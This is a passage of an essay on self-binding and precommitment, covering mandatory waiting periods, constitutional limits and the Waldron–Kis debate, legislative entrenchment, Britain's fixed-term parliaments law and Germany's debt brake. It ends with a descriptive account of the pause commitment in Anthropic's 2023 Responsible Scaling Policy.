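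The best wait therefore depends heavily on how many people need the delay. In the resignation example, the chance of impairment started at 60%. If a legislator had to set one wait for a large group and only 5% of its members were impaired at first, the best wait would be zero, even though the impairment halves every two days. Below a threshold of about 5.8%, delaying people with settled decisions does more harm than the wait prevents.

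Critics of laws that require women to wait before an abortion argue that many have firmly decided before they reach a clinic, so the wait only adds a second journey, more time off work and a later procedure. Supporters reply that some women are unsure or under pressure, and that an abortion is irreversible. But pressure from a partner or parent may well outlast a three-day wait. Where the law also sets a latest date for an abortion, the wait can prevent a woman who applies close to that date from having one. A terminally ill person who has asked for help to die may also lose capacity or die before a required wait ends.

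Legislators may also misjudge when a delay is needed. *Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) cites the economist Edward Glaeser's objection that lawmakers have the same biases as everyone else but less incentive to decide well, because they are choosing for other people. The objection is weaker against a delay that someone requests for herself. Ruth, for example, knows how long her episodes last and would have to live with the delay herself.

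Policymakers may add mandatory delays to prohibitions rather than replace prohibitions with them. Grossmann asked a sample of the American public to make rules for someone playing a risky game. The player could open up to 25 boxes, each worth $20, but one of them, chosen at random, wiped out all the winnings. Rule-makers could cap the number of boxes. Some knew that the player would decide immediately, others that he would decide a day later, and others that he would decide immediately but could revise his choice the next day. The extra time did not affect the caps they set, although they expected it to make the average player more cautious. Another group could impose a one-day wait as well as a cap, and those who imposed the wait did not relax the cap. Grossmann suggests that they meant the cap for reckless players and the wait for more moderate ones. The experiment is some evidence that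 legislators would also combine the two, though they might behave differently when dealing with a real problem.

### Delays in collective decisions

Legislatures also delay their own decisions. Most parliaments consider a bill in several stages, called readings, so a majority that forms in the heat of one debate has to hold until a later one. Some require much longer delays for constitutional amendments. Sweden's parliament has to pass the same amendment twice, with a general election in between, and must normally begin considering it at least nine months before that election.

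A second vote differs from a consumer's right to cancel because the constitutional amendment fails if the new parliament does nothing. The election between the votes also replaces some of the people who made the first decision and gives voters a chance to object.

Repeated votes work best against passions that fade, such as panic after a terrorist attack. They offer less protection against a governing party that wants to change the rules in its own favour, because it will still want the change after the election, which it may win. Members may also be less careful in the first vote. A member who knows the next parliament must vote again may let through an amendment she would otherwise oppose, much as the introduction agencies' clients signed because they could still reconsider.

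Long delays are also harmful when a change is urgent. Finland too normally requires an election between the two votes on a constitutional amendment, but its parliament can skip the wait if five-sixths of the votes cast are in favor of treating the amendment as urgent.

A majority can often skip the ordinary readings of a bill. In August 1911, when war with Germany seemed possible, the British House of Commons took the Official Secrets Bill through its second reading, committee stage and third reading in a single afternoon. A delay is harder to skip when another body controls it. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, even if the Commons wants to pass them sooner. The limit was about two years until 1949, when the Commons shortened it without the Lords' consent.

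## Constitutions as self-binding, and the objection that they bind other people

A delay leaves the final decision with the legislature. A constitution can go further and take some decisions away from ordinary majorities, for instance by guaranteeing a right and letting judges strike down laws that violate it. Defenders often describe this as a Ulysses contract that a people makes with itself.

The comparison goes back at least to Spinoza. In a passage quoted in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound*, he says that kings usually tell their judges to favour nobody, not even the king himself if he orders something unlawful, and that in this they follow Ulysses's example. Later versions describe a whole people binding itself, and *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) collects several examples. In 1871 the American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions the chains men put on in their sane moments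 so that they won't kill themselves in a frenzy. The economist Friedrich Hayek compared a constitution to Peter sober binding Peter drunk.

### The case for a constitutional Ulysses contract

Suppose the citizens of a country agree in a quiet year that the government should never imprison anyone without trial. They have seen that after a terrorist attack most people want suspects locked up at once, and that many later regret it. They add a right to a trial to their constitution and have a court enforce it. Ten years later a bomb goes off, parliament passes a law allowing detention without trial by a large majority, and the court strikes it down.

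This case is close to that of Ulysses at the mast. The citizens' forecast was specific, and their fear will probably pass. Most of those who want the detention law also approved the constitution, and they still value fair trials. The judges may be frightened too, but they can't lose their seats for disappointing voters. On Franklin-Hall's account, the earlier decision has authority because it expresses the citizens' lasting values better than the later one.

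*Ulysses and the Sirens*, by Elster, gives periodic elections as a real example of self-binding. On this reading, voters protect themselves from their own impulsiveness by giving up the power to dismiss their representatives whenever they like. In 1990 the philosopher Samuel Freeman applied the idea to judicial review, the power of courts to strike down legislation. Rothwell quotes his description of a constitution as a "rational and shared precommitment among free and equal sovereign citizens". This precommitment is meant to stop citizens from later changing their minds and abandoning a just constitution. That goes beyond protection from panic, since people can also change their minds calmly.

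In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) defended constitutional limits without relying on panic. As Kis explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), Holmes argues that a group can't decide anything together until it has a procedure for deciding, and that it can't accomplish much if the procedure is always open to change. The framers enable later generations to govern themselves by fixing the procedure.

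The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replies that this is "pre-decision", because a procedure doesn't rule out any particular result, whereas Ulysses ruled out swimming to the Sirens. Given this distinction, Holmes's argument supports a rule about how parliament counts votes but gives little support to a ban on income tax, since a parliament can function well with the power to tax incomes.

### Framers who bind somebody else

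By 2000 Elster had withdrawn his example about elections, on the grounds that no electorate had ever bound itself in this way. In *Ulises revisitado*, the Spanish version of an essay on constitutions, he suggests that politicians' motives better explain why voters can't recall them at will. The historian Jens Arup Seip had influenced him by telling him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this claim is too extreme but probably closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding.

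One of his examples comes from the French Revolution. In 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting. The assembly won the struggle that followed. Its constitution of 1791 included a rule, which the king had no part in making, that forbade him to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission.

Elster also imagines an assembly in which 51% of the members support strong property rights but expect to be outvoted soon. They write these rights into the constitution by a simple majority and require a 67% majority to remove them. In a later assembly, 34% of the members can then stop the other 66% from removing the rights. The original majority is guarding against losing a vote, not against its own madness or temptation. If only property owners could vote for the assembly, that majority may never have represented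 a majority of the population.

Some cases are closer to self-binding, as the table shows.

| Rule | Who made it | Whom it restrained |
|---|---|---|
| French limit on troops near the legislature, 1791 | The assembly | The king |
| Elster's imaginary property clause | 51% of an assembly | The other 49%, and later majorities |
| Hungary's powerful constitutional court, 1989–90 | Parliament | Itself and later parliaments |
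| Czech ban on the government running the central bank, 1992 | Parliament | A government drawn from its own majority |
| Japan's constitution, 1946 | American occupation forces | Japan |

Elster (2009) concludes in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* that neither "self-binding" nor "binding others" alone adequately describes what a legislature does when it writes a constitution, though each is partly right. The Hungarian parliament, for example, bound its successors as well as itself.

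The comparison with Ulysses also requires the framers to have better judgment than the people they restrain. Elster observes that countries tend to write constitutions in times of crisis, when there is little time to wait, so the framers' own judgment may be impaired. Framers can also share the fault that most needs correcting. Bulgaria's Turkish minority needed strong constitutional protection in 1991, but most of the assembly shared the public's hostility to Turks. The constitution they adopted protected minority rights less than any other new constitution in eastern Europe, and Elster attributes much of the protection it did provide to pressure from the Council of Europe. He expects framers to guard against sudden passions but not permanent ones.

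### Nobody outside to hold the rope

A person can bind herself by leaving her savings with a bank that will refuse to release them for a year. Elster points out that a society has no comparable outside enforcer, except for international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Its judges, soldiers and officials belong to the society and can be swayed by the same temptations. *Parchment and Politics* asks what could make a constitution binding, and why a popular president would obey a limit that stands in his way.

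In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012), Holmes himself rejects the analogy with Ulysses, who already commanded an obedient crew when he gave his order. A scattered population with no agreed way of making decisions can't give orders. Small elites can, and Holmes thinks they often bind themselves for their own advantage. A government that credibly promises to repay its debts can borrow at lower interest, so it has reason to keep the promise even when no popular movement is pressing it to default. This is strategic binding, like the ban on paying ransoms, and it works because lenders can take their money elsewhere. An unpopular minority usually has nothing comparable to withhold, so a government has much less self-interested reason to respect the minority's rights.

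An outside power can enforce a constitution's limits more firmly than the country itself can. But if it also decides what those limits are for, as the Americans did in Japan, the country is no longer binding itself. Kis is interested in a middle course, in which several states create a human rights court together and each accepts its rulings. For each country, most of the judges are then outsiders, but its government has agreed to the terms. However, the citizens who object to a ruling may never have wanted their government to agree.

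### Waldron's objection

Even if a whole people wrote its own constitution and found someone reliable to enforce it, Waldron would object to the comparison with Ulysses. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review of his book *Law and Disagreement*, explains that Ulysses knows the Sirens are dangerous and that he will soon forget it. Citizens who argue about rights disagree in good faith, both before the constitution comes into force and long afterwards, rather than alternating between clear sight and madness.

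Suppose a constitution guarantees free speech, and forty years later parliament limits how much candidates can spend on campaigns. Supporters of the limit think rich candidates drown out everyone else, while opponents think paying for leaflets is a way of speaking. The framers agreed on the words "free speech", perhaps because they couldn't have agreed on anything more precise. If the court strikes down the limit, it has chosen one side of an argument the framers never settled.

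It would be as if Maria had told Tom to stop her from being unfair to anyone at the party. At the end of the evening she suggests splitting the bill equally, but he thinks the people who drank less should pay less. Her instruction doesn't settle which is fair, so Tom can only act on his own opinion, which differs from hers. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) notes that judges often split five to four and decide by majority vote. Ulysses' crew didn't need to vote on what he meant because his order was clear.

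A more precise constitution might say that parliament must never limit campaign spending, and a court applying that rule really would be enforcing an earlier decision. But Waldron thinks this still wouldn't show why the earlier decision should prevail over a later one. In his view, the Ulysses model suits cases of aberration but fails when people change their minds in a genuine disagreement about what is reasonable.

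In Nora's calculation, Daniel's request for money counted against him because he was nine times as likely to make it if he was gambling. A calm and well-informed majority is about as likely to vote for a campaign spending limit as a confused one, so the court can infer almost nothing from the vote about whether anyone's judgment has failed. A judge who wants to reject the majority's view therefore has to argue against it, rather than dismiss it as a symptom of lost judgment like Ulysses' wish to reach the Sirens.

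Waldron also considers it disrespectful to treat the vote as a sign of impaired judgment. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he argues that calling someone a bearer of rights expresses confidence in her ability to think responsibly about her own interests and other people's. A theorist who holds this view can't easily assume that a rights-bearer's vote about rights is a lapse in judgment.

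The detention law is a harder case for Waldron, because panic can distort a majority's judgment. According to Kis, Waldron answers that panics are short, so a delay would deal with them and leave the final decision to the majority. But a delay wouldn't help a minority that most people have disliked for generations. Waldron limits his 2006 argument to countries where democratic institutions work reasonably well and most citizens take rights seriously, which leaves room for judicial review elsewhere. But as Bulgaria shows, the countries that most need such protection may be the least likely to adopt it.

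The historical record doesn't clearly favour courts or legislatures. Waldron points out that in the 1960s the British Parliament liberalized abortion law, legalized homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished capital punishment for murder without any court forcing it to. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. But he acknowledges the value of decisions such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools.

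### Kis's revised defence

Kis accepts that citizens disagree in good faith and that judges use their own judgment, but he denies that these facts rule out self-binding. He argues that the same reasoning would count against elected parliaments, because representatives are a tiny part of the population and don't take orders from voters. Yet Waldron regards government by an elected parliament as self-government.

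In Kis's version, a people binds itself to a procedure because that procedure is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. This argument does not require anyone to be drunk or frightened. He begins with a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which seems to favour deciding everything by referendum. If each of 101 voters has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two options, independently of the others, the majority will choose it about 84% of the time. With 10,001 such voters, the majority is practically certain to be right.

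Kis replies that each voter's 55% chance of being right won't stay fixed as the group grows. One vote among millions hardly ever decides anything, so few people have much reason to study a complicated question. If that chance falls to 49%, the majority in a group of 10,001 voters will be right only about 2% of the time. Members of parliament have more time, better advice and a real chance of affecting the result, so citizens can reasonably leave lawmaking to them.

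By the same arithmetic, nine judges would each need to be right about 66% of the time to match 101 legislators who are each right 55% of the time. Kis therefore bases his case for courts on judges' incentives rather than their numbers. Politicians sometimes vote for a law they know is mistaken, because their voters want it and they think the other party would do more harm in office. He thinks this is tolerable in ordinary policy but not when the law violates somebody's rights. Judges don't face the voters, and one person without political influence can bring a case before them and have it argued in detail.

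This gives the court a better reason to examine the spending limit. Members of parliament are already well known, so they may keep their seats more easily if a limit stops challengers from advertising. The court can suspect their motives without treating the public as impaired.

Kis also has to explain how a people can govern itself through judges who don't follow its instructions. Ulysses controlled his crew by telling them exactly what to do. Citizens control their representatives afterwards, by voting them out. Parliament can control the court by amending the constitution to overrule it, or by passing a revised law and making the judges reconsider the question.

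Waldron answers that people who disagree about rights also disagree about who reasons best about them, so they can't just agree to use the most reliable procedure. He adds that if overruling the court takes more than an ordinary majority, the judges' decision has an unearned advantage. Kis concedes that whether judicial review produces better decisions is an empirical question.

Kis's argument may well justify giving judges the last word on some matters, but it no longer has much to do with Ulysses. The crew ignored Ulysses because he had told them to, whereas Kis's court overrides parliament because the court is more likely to be right. That reason would be just as good if the framers had never thought about the issue, so the judges are more like arbitrators than like Ulysses's crew.

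In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2002) criticizes Waldron on different grounds. He argues that majority rule is not neutral between conflicting ideas of equal respect, because it is one of those ideas. He also argues that a legislature is not the same as the people. Congress had 535 members for more than 260 million Americans, and voters choose anonymously between a few candidates, often with their own finances in mind. A court that strikes down a law may therefore not be defying the people's considered view. But this doesn't show that the court is enforcing a view the people held earlier, so the argument supports judicial review more than the idea of self-binding.

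### Commitments that last or that nobody chose

In *Freedom and Time* (2001), the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld argues that a people governs itself over time, by making commitments and living up to them, rather than by following the majority's will at each moment. This is an attractive account of why a country might keep a promise that has become inconvenient. It is less useful in the dispute about campaign spending, where each side can claim to be living up to the commitment to free speech. It also treats a people as a single agent that lasts for centuries, and a citizen who rejects the commitment can object that she never made it.

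Rothwell would answer that a constitution may commit even people who had no part in writing it. In her view, both sides of the debate wrongly assume that people can be committed only to what they have imposed on themselves. She argues that whether someone is committed is often outside that person's control. If so, the fact that a constitution binds others would no longer be a decisive objection.

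Rothwell seems right that people have obligations they didn't choose. Someone may owe care to a parent without having agreed to it. But a Ulysses contract gets its authority from a request. Tom can tell Maria that he is keeping her keys because she asked him to, but nobody can tell a citizen that she asked for a constitution written before she was born. If she has inherited a commitment, someone still has to explain where it comes from, what it requires and why a court may enforce it against her vote. Rothwell's argument allows for such an explanation, but it would be a theory of political obligation rather than of self-binding.

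### Later generations

In 1988 Holmes asked, among other questions about the generational problem, how a government can rest on the consent of the governed if a convention has pre-empted their later consent. The problem grows as the people who approved the constitution die. If people vote from 18 and live to about 80, hardly anyone who approved it is alive 62 years later. P's directive, by contrast, applies to the man who wrote it, and he can revoke it while he is well if he regrets it.

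A comment in the online law journal Jotwell argues that old constitutions grow more disconnected from social reality as circumstances change, and that there is no reason to think American society would unravel if people stopped believing they must obey commands more than two centuries old. That may be too optimistic, because a settled procedure is valuable even if nobody now would have chosen it. Elster considers stability a more important reason for constitutional limits than restraining passion. But stability is a better reason to keep election rules than to keep one generation's opinion about property.

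A country could repair part of the problem by voting on its constitution every twenty years, much as Ruth renews her arrangement with her brother. The living would then have chosen the rules, and the government could no longer claim the authority of people who died long ago. But people who voted against the constitution would still have to obey it, as would those who came of age after the vote. If the constitution lapsed unless a majority approved it, a close vote could also leave the country with no agreed way of making laws. The country could instead keep the constitution unless a majority rejected it, but then the government would be treating people who didn't vote as if they had consented.

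Exit is a weaker remedy, because staying in a country doesn't amount to agreeing to its constitution. A citizen who leaves may lose her work, her language and her family, and another country has to admit her. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume compared this supposed consent to that of a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A state can withdraw from a treaty more easily than most people can emigrate, so the option to leave better justifies binding governments through an international court than binding citizens through a national one.

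Chatziathanasiou, in *Constitutions as Chains*, favours limits that are not too restrictive and workable ways to change them. This would give later generations more control than a vote every twenty years, because they could change one rule without putting all the others at risk. But it would also make it easier to remove protections such as the right to a trial in the week after a bombing.

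## Bodies that can amend the rules that bind them

If a country can change its constitution, somebody can remove the limits it sets, and often that is the body those limits restrain. While Ulysses couldn't reach the knots that bound him, a parliament that passes a law against its own bad habits can repeal it the next time it is tempted, so it is hard to see how the law binds it.

### Whether a legislature can tie its own hands

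Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. A later majority that wants bicycles back but falls short of two-thirds can repeal the added clause first and then the ban. If another clause protected the first, the majority could repeal that one beforehand. The drafters can prevent this with a single clause that protects both the ban and itself. Even then, a majority could get around the ban by telling the park police to concentrate on litter, or by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area".

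Whether a self-protecting clause works depends on what courts and officials accept. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes two ideas of an all-powerful parliament. A parliament with continuing sovereignty can pass any law except one that limits its successors, so the clause fails. One with self-embracing sovereignty can bind its successors too, by irrevocably giving up part of its own power. Hart thinks logic favours neither idea. Which one applies in a country is a factual question about the rules its courts follow, and British courts accept continuing sovereignty.

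The British rule is less settled when Parliament changes how laws are made rather than what they may contain. Suppose it fixes a minimum wage for engineers and provides that no later bill on their pay takes effect without their union's approval. Parliament could still legislate on the subject, but by withholding approval the union could make the wage as permanent as a ban on repeal would. Hart thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether the requirement binds later Parliaments. If a court settled the question, its authority to do so might come only from people accepting the decision afterwards.

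The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross saw a problem even for a body that follows its own amendment procedure, which Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, sets out step by step. Suppose a club's rule 10 says that a change to the rules is valid if and only if two-thirds of the members vote for it. Two-thirds of them vote for a new rule 10 that requires only a simple majority. The argument for the new rule is:

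1. A change is valid if and only if two-thirds of the members vote for it.
2. Two-thirds voted for the new rule 10.
3. So the new rule 10 is valid, and a change is valid if and only if a simple majority votes for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, so Ross held that a clause can't lawfully amend itself. Suber thinks it isn't enough to reply that the old rule applied until the vote and the new one afterwards, because the new rule gets its authority from the old one, so both must appear in the same argument. But he thinks the paradox has no legal force. Forty-seven American states have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes.

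The reply about dates seems better than Suber allows, because rule 10 can be read as governing changes only until the members replace it. On either view, the rule doesn't stop two-thirds of the members from abolishing the two-thirds requirement.

### What it costs to undo a rule

A rule that its maker can repeal still binds to the extent that repeal is burdensome. It also matters who bears the burden, because a legislature may not be deterred by one that falls on somebody else.

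| What protects the rule | What it takes to undo it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A higher vote threshold | Winning over opponents, usually with concessions | The majority, and taxpayers if the concessions cost money |
| Delay | Holding a majority together until the wait ends | The majority, and anyone who needed the change sooner |
| Publicity | Openly voting to abandon a promise | Members who must defend the vote at the next election |
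| Another body's consent | Persuading, pressuring or replacing that body | The majority, or the other body if it is punished for refusing |
| Reliance by outsiders | Compensating people who planned around the rule, or letting them down | Taxpayers if there is compensation, otherwise the outsiders |
| Reputation | Accepting that people will trust the next promise less | Often a later government |

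Publicity can discourage legislators from overriding a rule even when they can easily repeal it. In 1985 the US Congress capped the federal deficit in a law known as Gramm-Rudman. Nothing in the law prevented repeal, and Congress raised the caps several times by simple majority. Posner and Vermeule report that the legal scholar Paul Kahn still thought the law burdened later Congresses, because members might be willing to exceed the caps but not to take the blame for overriding them.

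Outsiders who relied on a rule may be able to sue if the body changes it. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment, which Congress later withdrew. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the rule, but that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages.

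Reputation is weaker protection, because the damage from breaking a promise comes later and a government that expects to lose office may not care about its successor's credibility. But reputation may be the main protection when the maker of a promise can change it without a vote, as with many company policies.

### Britain's fixed-term parliaments

Before 2011 a British prime minister could ask the Queen for an election when it suited the governing party. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act, which became law on 15 September 2011, set elections five years apart. An election could be held early only if two-thirds of all MPs (434 of 650) voted for it, or if the government lost a vote of no confidence and 14 days passed without the Commons expressing confidence in a government. The UK Government said at the time that the Act would provide stability, discourage short-term thinking and stop the manipulation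 of election dates.

The two-thirds threshold also served the coalition that passed it. In a Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Fixed-term Parliaments Bill* (2011), Lord Falconer read out an account of the coalition talks by David Laws, who had negotiated for the Liberal Democrats. Laws recalled the Conservative William Hague realizing that, without a supermajority requirement, the smaller party could walk out and force an election. The Liberal Democrats wanted to prevent the prime minister from doing the same. Each party was binding the other, and the coalition lasted its full five years. The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's report *The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* (2020) concluded that the Act had achieved this narrow purpose.

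The Act was less of an obstacle after that. In April 2017 Theresa May, who was well ahead in the polls, asked for an early election and won the vote by 522 to 13. An opposition party can't easily tell voters it would rather leave the government in office. She lost her majority in the election.

In 2019 Boris Johnson led a minority government that could not get its Brexit plans through Parliament. He tried three times to get an election under the Act.

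| Date in 2019 | What MPs voted on | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Motion under the 2011 Act | 298 | 56 | 434 |
| 9 September | Motion under the 2011 Act | 293 | 46 | 434 |
| 28 October | Motion under the 2011 Act | 299 | 70 | 434 |
| 29 October | Bill naming an election date | 438 | 20 | A simple majority |

Few MPs voted against the motions because many Labour and Scottish National Party members abstained, as HuffPost reported of the second motion. Under the two-thirds rule, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

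The bill that succeeded, which became law on 31 October, left the two-thirds rule in place and set an election for 12 December. It also let MPs settle the date, which the 2011 Act left to the prime minister. The Commons committee thought distrust of Johnson over the date had contributed to the deadlock. According to UK Parliament, MPs voted 315 to 295 against an amendment to hold the election on 9 December.

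The 438 votes for the bill would have met the two-thirds threshold. But Labour dropped its opposition only on the day of the vote, when other opposition parties were already prepared to support an election and the bill might have passed without Labour's votes. Labour said it changed its position because the European Union had just agreed to postpone Brexit, so Britain was no longer about to leave without a deal.

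Critics could call this the lapse the Act was meant to prevent, since Johnson wanted an election while he was ahead in the polls, and he won a majority of 80. In his defence, he told the Commons that Parliament had "run its course" (Hansard, *Early Parliamentary General Election*, 2019), and MPs had neither passed his programme nor replaced him. The defence seems stronger, because most of the opposition eventually agreed to an election and had a reason for waiting. In effect, the threshold delayed the election by about eight weeks.

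The repeal is harder to defend. Both main parties promised it in their 2019 manifestos, and on 24 March 2022 a new Act gave the prime minister back the power to request an election without a vote of MPs. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the Lord's Constitution Committee report*, ministers blamed the two-thirds rule for the deadlock. Replying to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, they denied that choosing the date gives a governing party an advantage, and listed early elections that had gone badly for the prime minister who called them, including those of 1951, 1970 and 2017. The early election Rishi Sunak called in 2024 also went badly for him.

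But Parliament could have fixed the deadlock by letting a simple majority of MPs call an election. The Lords committee had pointed out that a bill could bypass any higher threshold. Removing the vote altogether went further than the events of 2019 required, and it benefited the two parties most likely to supply the next prime minister.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany put its rule, the debt brake, in the constitution. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, needed 408 votes to approve it, and did so on 29 May 2009 by 418 to 109, with 48 abstentions. The brake limits the federal government's yearly structural deficit, which excludes the effects of booms and recessions, to 0.35% of GDP. In an emergency beyond the state's control, a majority of all Bundestag members can suspend the limit if they adopt a repayment plan. The Bundestag suspended it for each year from 2020 to 2023.

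In November 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court enforced the debt brake by stopping the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The coalition fell a year later in a dispute over the budget and the debt brake.

Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats promised to keep Germany's debt brake and won the election of 23 February 2025. Within two weeks, they and the Social Democrats had agreed to loosen it. The brake is in the constitution, so changing it takes two-thirds of both houses. The two parties and the Greens together held 520 of the 733 seats in the outgoing Bundestag but only 413 of 630 in the new one, seven short of two-thirds. They therefore recalled the old Bundestag, which stays in office until the new one meets. The Constitutional Court rejected opponents' requests to stop the session.

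On 18 March the outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed. Three days later the Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved it with 53 of its 69 votes. The new Bundestag met on 25 March.

The amendment exempts defence and some other security spending above 1% of GDP from the brake, lets the states borrow a little, and allows a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure. The two parties needed the Greens' votes to reach two-thirds. In return, the Greens obtained €100 billion of the fund for climate and economic transformation and a condition that the fund pay for *additional* investment.

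The case for calling this a lapse is that the brake exists to stop politicians from spending now and leaving later taxpayers with the debt. Merz reversed his promise as soon as he won, and he relied on the votes of members whom voters had just replaced, because the new members would probably have refused. The defence exemption also has no upper limit or expiry date.

Defenders can point to new facts. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in the days after the German election the American president quarrelled publicly with Ukraine's president and suspended military aid to the country. Germany had less reason than in 2009 to assume that the United States would defend Europe. The emergency clause is meant for temporary shocks, so it was a poor fit for rearmament, which takes many years. The outgoing members also had full legal authority, and more than two-thirds of them agreed.

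This justification is stronger for the defence exemption than for the infrastructure fund, because the neglect of Germany's bridges and railways was already well known by March 2025. A government can still change its mind by reconsidering old facts, and many economists had long argued that the debt brake discouraged useful investment. But Merz had heard those arguments before the election, which makes the timing look more like political convenience.

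Later events give some support to both sides. The 2026 federal budget, passed in November 2025, planned more than €180 billion of new borrowing, including the special funds. The government's council of economic advisers complained that some of the infrastructure money was replacing ordinary spending, despite the Greens' condition. A commission began work in September 2025 on a more lasting reform of the brake. Any further amendment before the next election would probably need votes from the far-right AfD or the Left. The Christian Democrats refuse to cooperate with either party, so the loosened brake may be harder to change than the original was.

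### Handing the decision to another body

A government can also give up the decision itself. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why a government that reasons well at every step might want to. Suppose inflation of π per cent does harm of π²/2, but each point above what the public expects brings a benefit of 4, because it temporarily raises employment. If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government does best by creating 4% inflation, which brings a benefit of 16 and harm of 8. People foresee this and expect 4%, so the benefit disappears and the harm of 8 remains. If the government couldn't break its promise, inflation would be zero and there would be no harm.

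Kenneth Rogoff's answer in 1985 was to appoint an inflation-averse central banker, whom Lohmann later proposed making subject to an override. If the banker counts the harm from inflation double, she chooses 2% inflation, and the harm to the public falls from 8 to 2. Rogoff did not recommend a banker who cares only about inflation, because she would respond more weakly to shocks.

Under a debt brake, the people who want to borrow also vote on whether to loosen the limit. At an independent central bank, people who don't face re-election make the monthly decisions, and the government has to openly take back the power it delegated before it can interfere. Levinson and Sachs (2015) count transferring decisions to different people as a form of entrenchment, alongside devices such as gerrymandering.

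How firmly such a commitment binds depends on who can reverse it. The Bank of England controls interest rates under an ordinary Act of 1998, which Parliament could repeal. The Act lets the Treasury give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances, subject to Parliament's approval within 28 days. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees. The treaty gives the bank better protection from a government seeking re-election, but it would also make a mistake in the bank's design much harder to correct.

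### Binding later legislatures

Posner and Vermeule think American legislatures should be free to entrench ordinary laws against their successors. Entrenchment could make a promise to repay debt, like the one in Holmes's example, more credible to lenders. It could also help when members of Congress agree that some military bases must close but each expects to give in to local voters. They could commit themselves to the closures before anyone knows which bases are on the list.

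Posner and Vermeule also argue that legislatures bind their successors all the time. A council that bans bicycles from a park could require a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. It could also replace the park's smooth paths with gravel, so that a later majority that wanted bicycles back would have to pay to repave them. Posner and Vermeule ask why the voting rule should be illegitimate if the gravel is legitimate.

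The main objection is that entrenchment gives a past majority too much power over a present one. A party that briefly controls Congress could forbid tax increases forever. Posner and Vermeule answer that such a party could already do lasting harm by selling public land cheaply or abolishing the army, and that nobody concludes legislatures should lose those powers.

This answer overlooks that a later majority can decide repaving is worth the money but, under the voting rule, still needs the consent of people who disagree. The rule also treats the two sides unequally, like Elster's imaginary property clause, which a bare majority could adopt but not remove. Part of this objection would disappear if an entrenched law needed the same majority to pass as to repeal, as the debt brake did.

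Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes a constitutional version of the objection from the legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who argue that an entrenched law would work like a constitutional amendment passed without the required procedure. Posner and Vermeule reply that such a law would still be weaker than an amendment, because it couldn't override the constitution and an amendment could override it. That is true, but the amendment procedure also ensures broad agreement before ordinary majorities lose the power to change a policy, and a law passed by a bare majority lacks that agreement.

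Posner and Vermeule's best example of entrenchment in practice has become less convincing since they wrote about it in 2002. The US Senate's rules require sixty votes to end debate on most matters, and they prevent a simple majority from changing that requirement. Posner and Vermeule noted that later Senates had obeyed these rules. In November 2013, however, 52 senators voted to reinterpret the rule, without changing its wording, so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations. In 2017, 52 senators voted to extend this to Supreme Court nominations.

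## Anthropic's commitment to pause, from 2023 to 2026

A company can usually change its own published rules at a board meeting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, changed one of its rules in February 2026, withdrawing most of a promise to stop work on models it couldn't make safe. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of the safety frameworks AI developers use to set out which risks require which safeguards before they train or release a model.

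### The 2023 policy

The policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model showed a certain capability, Anthropic would either have specified safeguards in place or stop. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, and put its own Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with the risk from people using search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 by succeeding half the time on a list of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

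Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

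Anthropic wanted the trigger to come early, much as P wants his doctors to act on his first symptoms. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. The effective compute of a model that just passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next without the model becoming dangerous.

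The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Anthropic had to publish any change before acting on it but didn't need an outsider's consent. Although it had specified the trigger for a pause in some detail, it had given no one else the power to enforce one.

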